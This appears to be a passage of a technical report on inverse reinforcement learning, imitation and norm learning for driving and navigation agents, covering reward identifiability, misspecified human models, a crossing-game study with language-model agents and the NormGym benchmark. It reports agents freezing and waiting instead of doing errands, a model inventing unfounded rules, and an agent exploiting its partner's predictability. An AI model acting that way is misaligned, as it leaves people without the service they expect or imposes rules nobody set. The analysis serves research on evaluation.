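Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which limits what their method can learn. A policy that matches the expert's average total for each feature earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. The method can therefore perform almost as well as the expert without finding the expert's true reward function. But if drivers also care about not startling people and no feature measures that, the guarantee of near-expert performance doesn't cover it.

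For the second step, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common assumptions. One is that people always act optimally. The other two allow for some randomness, and the best known of these is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. The number β, unrelated to the β used for coverage earlier, describes how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. In between, they often make mistakes that lose little reward, but rarely ones that lose a lot.

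### What an 88% yield rate reveals

Suppose that drivers yield at a crossing 88% of the time and otherwise go first. Under the Boltzmann assumption,

β × [Q(yield) − Q(go)] = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

The recordings determine this product but not the two numbers multiplied to get it. The same recordings could come from drivers who strongly prefer to yield but choose carelessly, or from drivers who weakly prefer to yield but choose carefully. The difference matters if the builder then adds a penalty of 1 for yielding, perhaps to represent the energy a heavy vehicle uses to get moving again.

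| | Strong preference, careless choice | Weak preference, careful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of yielding | 2 | 0.5 |
| β | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted yielding in the recordings | 88% | 88% |
| Advantage of yielding after the new cost | 1 | −0.5 |
| Predicted yielding by people after the new cost | 73% | 12% |
| What a reward-maximising planner then does | Always yields | Never yields |

This ambiguity is harmless if the whole reward comes from the same recordings, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the Boltzmann model, if only β is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. The ambiguity matters when the builder adds a cost measured on another scale. Recordings of drivers who face that cost would help, since 73% and 12% are easy to tell apart.

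Without the new cost, a planner that maximises either reward always yields, though only 88% of the drivers it learned from did. This is an improvement if the other 12% were careless, but if only 45% of drivers had yielded, the planner would never yield. The planner always does what most drivers did, while behavioural cloning also reproduces what the minority did, as often as they did it.

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies if the action people take most often is also the best one by their own goals, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The proof assumes unlimited data, a correct model of what each action leads to, and the correct discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

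### Many goals for the same behaviour

Even perfect choices would leave the goal uncertain. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, a policy that takes action a₁ in state *s* is optimal if, for every other action *a*,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

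and the same holds in every other state, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows. Here V(s′) is the total future reward from the next state, s′, if the person keeps following the policy. If every state has the same reward, V is the same everywhere and the two sides are always equal. A constant reward therefore makes any behaviour optimal, including driving into people.

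An algorithm can exclude this useless answer by preferring rewards under which the recorded policy is clearly better than the alternatives. But that preference does not show why a driver yielded to a pedestrian. The driver may care about the pedestrian, fear a fine or expect the pedestrian to step out anyway.

| Reason for yielding | Ordinary crossing with a traffic camera | No camera | Pedestrian clearly waiting for the car to pass |
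|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the pedestrian | Yields | Yields | Yields |
| Fear of a fine | Yields | Goes | Yields |
| Expecting the pedestrian to go first | Yields | Yields | Goes |

Recordings from the ordinary crossing can't show which of the three reasons the driver has, and a car that learned the wrong one would behave badly somewhere else. More varied recordings can help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity. But the builder has to think of the relevant variations, and a driver who fears fines may behave well in those too because a researcher's camera is running.

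Another option is to keep several explanations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) compute a probability for each possible reward function instead of choosing one. If a car gave each of the three reasons a probability of one third, it could yield whenever going first would be very bad according to any of them. It would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but it wouldn't treat the absence of a traffic camera as permission to go.

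### Whether behaviour can separate goals from mistakes

So far, the builder has assumed a rule for people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if an algorithm has to infer that rule as well. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is π, any pair that satisfies

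p(R) = π

explains everything the person does. For a driver who always yields, the possible pairs include:

- The driver wants to protect pedestrians and plans sensibly.
- The driver wants to harm pedestrians and always chooses the worst way to do it.
- The driver's only goal at each moment is to take exactly the action that he or she takes.
- The driver wants nothing and yields regardless.

All four predict the same behaviour, so more recordings cannot tell them apart, even if the recordings cover every possible environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, without assumptions about the planner, an agent that acts on goals inferred this way may do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

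The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Their argument against this solution is as follows:

1. Running any valid planner on its reward function produces the policy, so every pair contains at least the information needed to describe the policy, apart from a short instruction to run it.
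2. A short addition to a description of the policy is enough to build either of the last two explanations. They are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. A sensible account has to contain more. It has to specify, for example, how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, and which choices count as mistakes at all.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the sensible account into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

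The third step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what is rational. The fourth step would stand even if, as one could object, "wants to get home without hurting anyone, and plans a few seconds ahead" is itself the shortest way to describe a driver's behaviour. That would produce only a near tie with the degenerate explanations, and the explanation that the driver wants harm and plans backwards would still be about as simple as the one that the driver wants safety and plans well.

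The result also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a very short description, but choosing that language would mean supplying the answer in advance.

A better objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One example might be that people rarely work hard to get what they hate. A builder can add such assumptions. Asking drivers what they want can also help, but the builder must then assume that their answers are usually honest and accurate.

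The theorem therefore rules out inferring goals from behaviour alone, but leaves open inferring them with outside help, such as the Boltzmann assumption, which excludes a driver who plans backwards. The practical question is how badly that assumption distorts the inferred goals when it is wrong.

### Wrong assumptions about people

This is hard to settle by studying real people, because researchers have no independent record of their true reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overestimating their control over chance events. They placed the simulated people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An algorithm calculated the exact probability of each reward function from up to 30 recorded steps.

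When the algorithm wrongly treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than its starting guess. In one grid world, a short-sighted person took a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. Using the Boltzmann model, the algorithm would infer that the person valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one. Similarly, a driver who crowds a cyclist because they look only a few seconds ahead could appear not to mind crowding cyclists.

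When the algorithm assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength, it often still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption.

Chan and colleagues also found that irrationality can make goals *easier* to infer if the algorithm models it correctly. In the random worlds, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could reveal more about a goal than perfect rationality did. They then simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible reward functions. In the table, the middle column converts their average log loss into a probability, and the last column comes from a second inference algorithm.

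| How far ahead the driver planned | Typical probability given to the true reward | Score of a car that maximised the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.86 |

With four options, 25% is no better than guessing. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward function was, so the merge revealed almost nothing about the driver's goals. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. That makes their goals easier to infer, but it also makes their driving a bad example for an AI to imitate.

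In the last row, the algorithm estimated the reward poorly, but the car still scored 0.86 on the original task. A good score in familiar traffic is therefore weak evidence that a car has inferred the right goal.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of people can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who differs only slightly from the model but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because the person's behaviour has to differ from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

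They also prove a more hopeful result:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here θ is the list of numbers that defines the true reward and θ̂ is the inferred list. *D* measures how far the model's predictions differ from what people do, averaged over the states they visit, and *c* is a positive constant. Halving *D* halves the limit on the error. The main condition is roughly that if strengthening a preference makes an action less likely, strengthening it further never makes that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

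Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as their model of the person improved. They used three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Ten people played the game, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a clone on these games to stand in for the players. They then started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually mixed in the clone's behaviour, and the inferred reward became more accurate as the model got closer to the clone.

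This is encouraging, but the unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to that assumption and to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically very close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for hitting someone differ by only 0.002, but the first encourages hitting people and the second discourages it.

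Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that any error in the algorithm's discount rate, however small, can result in a distance of about 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, which they consider very large. In 2022 they had thought that a nearly correct rate would presumably give a nearly correct ranking.

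The guarantee fails because a reward function can contain large terms that cancel at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a reward function gives 90 points for entering a lay-by and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. (A small penalty for staying makes longer visits cancel too.) If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, the later loss counts as 90, so visiting the lay-by doesn't change the total. An algorithm that assumes this rate can't determine whether the lay-by terms belong in the reward. If the correct rate is 5%, the loss counts as 95, and a planner using those terms will avoid the lay-by. If the terms were a thousand times larger, they could outweigh everything else in the reward, including the terms that protect pedestrians.

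An algorithm that favors small, simple rewards would be unlikely to add such terms, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. The builder must then make sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns what an algorithm cannot guarantee, while Hong and colleagues tested a few natural biases with very simple rewards. A driving system with a short list of well-chosen features is probably closer to the conditions in those experiments.

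Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong assumptions about the consequences of actions. Around people, those assumptions include how others will respond. If a driver edges forward because the pedestrian has always stopped at that point, an algorithm that assumes the pedestrian will keep walking will infer that the driver is aggressive.

A system could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over the Boltzmann assumption as very limited, and Shah's team blamed this on their own deep-learning planner.

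### Robots in corridors

Two people who meet in a corridor usually both move a little to one side. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a robot to take part in this by modelling everyone's paths together. If *x* is a complete set of paths, one for each person and one for the robot, its probability is

p(x) = exp(−θ · f(x)) / Z.

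The features f(x) measure properties such as speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles. The weights θ combine them into a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises a feature's weight when its average is higher in the model's paths than in the recorded ones, lowers it when the average is lower, and stops when the averages match.

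Many probability distributions could match those averages. This one has the most entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond them. The model also treats passing on the left and passing on the right as separate choices, each with its own range of natural paths, which keeps the robot from averaging them into a path straight at the other person.

The robot looks for the most probable set of paths for itself and the people around it, then plans to follow its own path and uses the others as predictions of how people will move. Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the method on a real robot in an office, and people judged its paths to be more human than those of other methods. This is evidence that the paths resemble human ones, which matters for predictability, but a path that looks human can still be inconsiderate. Where copying pedestrians isn't desirable, an operator can teach the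 robot to behave differently by steering it by remote control.

The method assumes that everybody cooperates so that all can reach their destinations comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this reasonable for an office but not for an evacuation. Even in an office, somebody reading a phone may not move aside. The robot has to notice this early and replan, because its original path relied on that person to make half of the room needed to pass.

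In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau also infer costs for moving through crowds, aiming to respect people's comfort zones. A robot that has learned such costs can take a detour when the shortest path would bring it too close to someone.

### When people care about each other

Inferring goals is harder when a recording shows several people, because the algorithm has to work out each person's reward and who cares about which outcome. If a driver's goal includes a pedestrian's welfare, the correct interpretation of the driver's actions also depends on the driver's expectations about the pedestrian.

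The crossing game can show this. Ignore the cost of changing speed, so that the player who passes first gets 100 points and the other gets 50. A collision costs the driver 100 points and the pedestrian 150. Suppose the driver gives the pedestrian's score a weight of *w* relative to his own, and believes that the pedestrian will go regardless with probability *q*. If the driver waits, the pedestrian passes first. The expected scores are:

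| Driver's choice | Driver's score | Pedestrian's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 100 |
| Go | 100 − 200*q* | 50 − 200*q* |

Adding *w* times the pedestrian's score to the driver's, waiting is better when

*w* > (1 − 4*q*) / (1 + 4*q*).

A driver who is sure that the pedestrian will stop waits only if he cares more about the pedestrian's score than his own (*w* above 1). If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the pedestrian will go anyway, a weight of 0.43 is enough to make him wait. If he thinks the chance is above 25%, he waits even if he is completely selfish. All of these drivers wait, so their records are the same and don't show what each driver expected the pedestrian to do.

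The difference matters when a machine is given the driver's goal. A car with the selfish driver's reward waits only to avoid a collision. If better sensors let it predict with certainty that the pedestrian will jump back, it will go, whereas a car with the generous driver's reward will still wait.

Yang and colleagues measured something similar in their recorded games. Social value orientation is an angle that describes how much weight a player gives the other's payoff, with 0° for complete selfishness and 90° for complete altruism. In the smoothest crossings, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player claiming priority and the other giving way. The sum stayed below 90° in collisions, and it rises above 90° when both players hold back. Since the researchers calculated these angles from the state of the game, a high angle might reflect generosity or just caution.

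Neither demonstrations nor optimised rewards can, arguably, fully reveal the norms people follow when they coordinate, partly because good coordination can look like a poor choice for the individual. A player who slows down early to let the other player see who will go first may lose points. If the reward features measure only points and collisions, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will treat this courtesy as a mistake, and a planner that maximises the inferred reward will leave it out.

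## Testing whether the agent has learned the rule or only the pattern

A norm is a shared expectation about what is permitted, which people uphold by reacting to breaches. An agent can comply with a norm in every recorded situation without having learned it, because any finite set of actions fits more than one rule. Suppose a log records a driver approaching a zebra crossing ten times. Six times, someone was waiting at the painted stripes and the driver stopped. The other four times, nobody was there and the driver carried on. On the eleventh approach, someone is waiting where roadworks have removed the stripes.

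| Rule | Someone waiting at the stripes (6 approaches) | Nobody waiting (4 approaches) | Someone waiting, no stripes (the eleventh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for anyone waiting to cross | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Stop for anyone waiting at painted stripes | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Stop for anyone waiting, but only on the first ten approaches | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |

This is an old puzzle in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein as saying that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any action can be made to fit one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Saul Kripke's example of a person who has only ever added small numbers. That person's sums also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers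 are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule the person meant. A car's builder needs only the weaker claim that the log doesn't determine which rule the car has learned. A preference for simple rules excludes the rule that expires after ten approaches. But the stripes rule is about as simple as the right one and fits the log just as well, so the builder has to test the car in a situation where the two rules require different actions.

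### Three principles from the crossing game

Yang and colleagues argue that copying human behaviour misses the norms behind it, and that a machine coordinates better if someone states those norms explicitly. They looked for the norms in the 3,456 rounds of the crossing game that 96 people played. They grouped the collisions separately, sorted the other rounds into three bands by the players' total score, and split each band by who went first. In the highest-scoring rounds, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the lowest-scoring rounds without a collision, both players sped up and then both slowed down before one passed.

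Comparing the groups gave them three principles. One is that the outcome should be predictable early. To measure this, they trained a small network to read the last second of play and estimate the probability *p* of each possible ending: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

h = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

which is 0 when one ending is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. Adding this up over the round gives a total that was usually below 5.27 in the best rounds. An average round lasted 6.2 seconds, so 5.27 corresponds to an average uncertainty of about 0.85.

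Another principle is that the players' regard for each other should be complementary. One should press ahead and the other give way, so that their social value orientation angles, described earlier, add up to about 90°.

The remaining principle, awareness of who has the advantage, has no single measure. The researchers turned it into advice that a player with a better starting position or speed should accelerate, and any other player should hold its speed at first. Later in the round, the vehicle may be more assertive and the pedestrian should yield more, because the pedestrian loses more points in a collision.

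The researchers then wrote the principles into the prompts for five language models and gave the models the running entropy and angles. In the two-second replay test, three of the five had a lower estimated collision risk than people in the same situations and were as likely as people to go first. For comparison, the researchers tried a plain prompt with only an explanation of the game, one with an instruction to predict the other player's next move before choosing, and a risk-averse one in which avoiding a collision came before going first.

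Language models respond too slowly to play the game live, so the researchers trained a small network for each of the four prompts to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Twenty-four new people each played 18 rounds with each of the four networks. The researchers told them that the pairings worked as in the original experiment, so the players did not know that every partner was a network. The scores below are approximate because they combine the ratios in the paper with the average of about 83 points for human pairs.

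| Person's partner | Partner's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Predict the other player first | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Risk-averse | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 83 |

The agent with the principles scored 43% more in total than human pairs did, and its human partners gained even more than it did. The agent that predicted the other player's next move did nearly as well for itself, but its partners scored less than half as much, so it evidently used its predictions mostly for its own benefit.

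Much of the improvement over human pairs came from caution alone. The risk-averse prompt contains none of the three principles, yet it beat human pairs by about 28%, and the principles added only 12% to that. The paper also reports a nearly fourfold gain over the plain prompt, but much of that gain is due to how badly the plain prompt did. With that prompt, DeepSeek held its speed in two thirds of its decisions in the replay test, and two players collide if they both hold their speed from a balanced start.

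### Whether the imitators could have learned the principles

To test whether recordings alone could teach the same thing, Yang and colleagues trained four imitators on the human rounds. One learned from every round, one from the rounds without a collision, one from the best two bands and one from only the best band. The imitators then played 1,000 rounds in each role against each other and the four prompted agents, but never with people. Each round started from random positions and speeds.

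No imitator did as well as the agent with the principles, and the one trained only on the best rounds did worst of the four. The researchers suggest this is because it had never seen anyone recover from a bad start, but it also had the fewest examples, which could explain part of the result. The researchers conclude that an agent can't learn the logic of human coordination through imitation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the winning agent was itself a behavioural clone, with the same small network, training method and inputs as the human imitators. It learned only from the decisions of a language model that had the principles, the entropy and the angles, and never received these itself. So copying actions can produce play this good if the demonstrator is good enough. The networks differed in whose actions they copied, and perhaps in how many. The human imitators learned from at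 most 6,924 decisions, while the language model made several decisions from each of the same starting points.

The experiment also doesn't show what a larger imitator could learn from people. A network this small, trained from scratch on a few thousand noisy decisions, may miss a pattern that a large pretrained model would find. The researchers derived the principles, the 5.27 threshold and the outcome predictor from the same recordings, then tested them with new people in the same game. Nobody yet knows whether the principles would help in a corridor or at a four-way junction.

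It is also doubtful that the advice about advantage makes the agent considerate. It tells the vehicle to be more assertive because it has less to lose. On a street, that would mean a person who could be killed gives way to a driver who risks only a damaged bumper. The advice does help break ties. When each agent played a copy of itself, those without any sense of advantage scored lower because both copies tended to do the same thing. But a rule that the vehicle always waits would break ties just as well, and the game's total score doesn't favor either rule. The human players tended to let the vehicle go first, so an agent that always waited might initially confuse them.

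In a further test, the researchers took an agent that imitated people and trained it further by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only its score, the trained agent had an estimated collision risk of about 15%. Adding rewards for the principles cut this to about 5%, and the agent had the highest total score in an enlarged tournament. It had practised against many of its opponents, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against unfamiliar ones.

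### A good map and a wrong turn

An imitator can learn structure that nobody labelled. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained language-model-style networks to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its start, destination and earlier turns. One network learned from random routes, and 99% of its turns were legal. But it performed worse when the researchers forced it to take detours, and the map they reconstructed from its routes contained many streets that don't exist. They concluded that it had not learned the real map.

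In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside this model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also altered that activity so that it represented the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. For nearly every intersection they could test, the model then made the right final turn in at least one case, which indicates that it was using the map to choose its turns.

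The illegal turns had another cause. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, where the representations can interfere with one another. When a ride has gone on for a long time but is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens and the model can mistake one intersection for another. Only 0.1% of situations in training were like this, compared with 5.4% in one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal or removed the interference, most of the illegal turns became much less likely.

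A failed test doesn't prove that an imitator never learned the rule, because it may have learned the rule and failed to apply it. The danger to someone standing in the road is the same either way, but a builder who assumes that the rule is missing may collect the wrong data. Some scores used to judge a model's map have the same weakness. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a different training objective produced a more consistent map, judging partly by how often the model gave the same continuation after two different routes to the same place. But Beckmann and colleagues lowered their model's score on a similar measure from 0.98 to 0.17 by moving the destination further away, even though the model still tracked its own location.

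In the original taxi study, the model trained on random wanderings coped better with detours than models trained on nearly shortest routes. As in the crossing game, examples of only the most efficient behaviour were poor training for unusual situations.

### Learning a rule that nobody states

Norms differ from one place to the next, and a newcomer has to learn them on arrival. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. The benchmark simulates public places, such as a café, on a grid. The model plays a newcomer with two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and shares the room with five to nine scripted agents. One hidden norm applies to everyone. Any agent that breaks it gets a red X for one step, and the newcomer also loses points for its own violations.

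All 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't have learned them in training. In one, everyone must leave by the left door. In others, agents may move only on even-numbered turns, must queue in a zigzag, or must sit in the area assigned to their shirt colour.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then freeze that hypothesis and test the newcomer in new episodes, half in the café and half in a different place. In every test, the shortest route to completing both errands breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both without ever breaking the norm.

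| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than obeying it. The small drop in new places suggests that the better models learned something more general than a route through one café. The human figure takes the best of about four people for each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but overstates how well an average person would do.

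An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning shows why the benchmark counts errands and breaches together. When trained without penalties, it completed every errand in the café but usually broke the norm. When trained with penalties for breaches and collisions, it completed only about 11% of its errands and spent more than half its steps waiting. This behavior resembles the freezing robot problem, and a test that counted only breaches would have given the agent a good score.

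### What other people's compliance reveals

The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their statements of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but changed its mind only after one of its own moves was punished.

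In this benchmark, every breach brings a red X, so one unpunished move should have disproved the belief. Even if only one breach in twenty were punished, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000.

The setup may have contributed to this failure. According to the paper's appendix, a model's memory held the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps on which someone had been punished, so older examples of compliance disappeared. The prompt also described the model's own punishments in words, while other agents' punishments appeared as marks in the picture. Li and colleagues don't report a run with a full record of everyone's behaviour, which would show how much of the failure was due to limited memory.

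People treat compliance as evidence. Most of the human players said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes an experiment in which a teacher who claims to know all about a toy shows children only one thing it does. The children infer that the toy does nothing else, and explore it less than they do if the teacher was interrupted. They learn from what the teacher left out, which a learner that only copied the demonstration could not do.

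Researchers had already proposed ways for machines to learn from compliance. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that learning from violations is hard where nearly everyone complies. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models people as treating both norms and desires as possible causes of an action. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), each agent assumes the others already know the norms and plan around them, so it considers a possible norm more probable when it sees an action that complies with it.

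For example, suppose a newcomer gives a 10% chance to the idea that a rug in the café is off limits. If it isn't, half the customers whose shortest route crosses the rug will walk over it. After *n* customers in a row have gone around it, the probability that there is a norm is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ),

which is 78% after five customers and 99% after ten. Nobody had to break the rule. Customers whose shortest route avoids the rug anyway provide no evidence, so the newcomer needs some idea of where people are trying to go.

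The calculation will also lead the newcomer to learn a rule that doesn't exist if the customers are only following one another or the rug is wet.

### Mistaking a habit for a rule

Li and colleagues also checked whether a successful model was only copying what the other agents did. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door.

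The paper is inconsistent about what went wrong. Its main text says that the model never mistook the irrelevant habit for the norm. Its appendix says that, when the bottom door was forbidden, the model seemed to incorporate the habit directly, treating the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. The appendix is more accurate, because the model built a false rule out of the habit and missed the real one. The two statements could both be true in a narrow sense, since the model apparently didn't conclude that everyone must pause after every move.

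False rules were common even without a planted habit. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the norm or the task. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but then invented an exit route and some forbidden areas. An agent that invents rules may pass the test while taking pointless detours, or may expect people to obey those rules.

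Extra training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its accuracy from 53% to 80%, but it still never succeeded in the full benchmark. The best mixture of training tasks raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes). Even then, the model hardly learned from other agents' behaviour. A larger model might gain more.

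These norms are also easier to detect than most real ones because they never change and punishment is immediate and visible to all. In real life, someone may only sigh when another person cuts ahead of them in a queue.

### A test for a crossing agent

The studies above suggest a procedure for testing an agent that will share a road with people:

1. **Write down rival rules.** The tester lists simple rules that fit the demonstrations, such as stopping for people and stopping for stripes, and builds cases where they disagree. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) offers a useful design from simulated physics. A model sees half a second of motion that is identical under two rules, then has to predict five seconds in which the rules lead to clearly different results.
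2. **Change the layout.** The tester moves the crossing, removes the stripes, or has the pedestrian come from the other side or in a wheelchair. The right response should change only where the norm gives a reason for it.
3. **Add an irrelevant habit.** All the other cars might pause twice before each junction. The tester runs the same cases with and without the habit, because an agent chosen for its perfect score may do worse the second time by luck alone.
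4. **Let the partners react.** Some should be ordinary people, and some should be simulated pedestrians trained to take advantage of the agent, since a replayed pedestrian can do neither job.
5. **Score safety and consideration separately.** Collisions and near-misses belong in one score. The other can include how long people wait, how often they have to change speed and whether they felt rushed. A combined score could let a fast, rude agent make up for its rudeness with the time it saves.

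If the agent fails, examining its internal activity may show whether it lacks the rule or only misapplies it. Beckmann and colleagues could do this because they had the true map of Manhattan to compare with the model's, but nobody has a similar reference for good manners.

The number of trials matters as much as their design. Suppose an agent hurts no one in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails less than about once in 100 trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general rule that after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

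A car that met 50 pedestrians a day and failed with 1% of them would fail about every other day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to be independent and resemble the streets where the car will drive. The crossing study's 24 participants played 432 rounds with each agent, but 18 rounds with one person provide much less information than one round with each of 18 people.

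Three hundred trials are much more useful for finding common rudeness. An agent that cuts in front of one pedestrian in ten would almost certainly do so many times during the test, but someone has to notice the behavior. The medical guide advises researchers who report no adverse effects to consider how thoroughly they looked for them. A log of positions and speeds can record a collision but miss a cyclist who was frightened and went home.

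## Adding rewards, simulated practice and stated reasons

When an imitator fails, collecting more recordings of careful driving will still yield few near-misses and few pedestrians taking advantage of a timid car. A builder can instead keep the existing recordings and add something they lack. Besides expert corrections through DAgger, the main options are a reward for avoiding harm, practice in simulation, and written reasons for the behaviour the builder wants.

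### A reward for avoiding crashes

An early large-scale test came from researchers mostly at Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces. They trained a policy to maximise

expected total reward + λ × (average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs).

The second term is ordinary behavioural cloning. The reward in the first term only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the penalty grows as it gets closer. The reward doesn't cover when to yield, how to merge or how fast to drive, so the policy has to learn those from the recordings.

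The number λ sets how much reward the policy will give up to stay close to what people did. Take the driver from the start of the report, who braked in eight of ten approaches to a zebra crossing. Suppose that holding speed there costs 1 point of expected reward and braking costs nothing. The best probability of braking, *p*, maximises

−(1 − *p*) + λ[0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*)].

| λ | Best probability of braking |
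|---|---|
| Cloning only | 80% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

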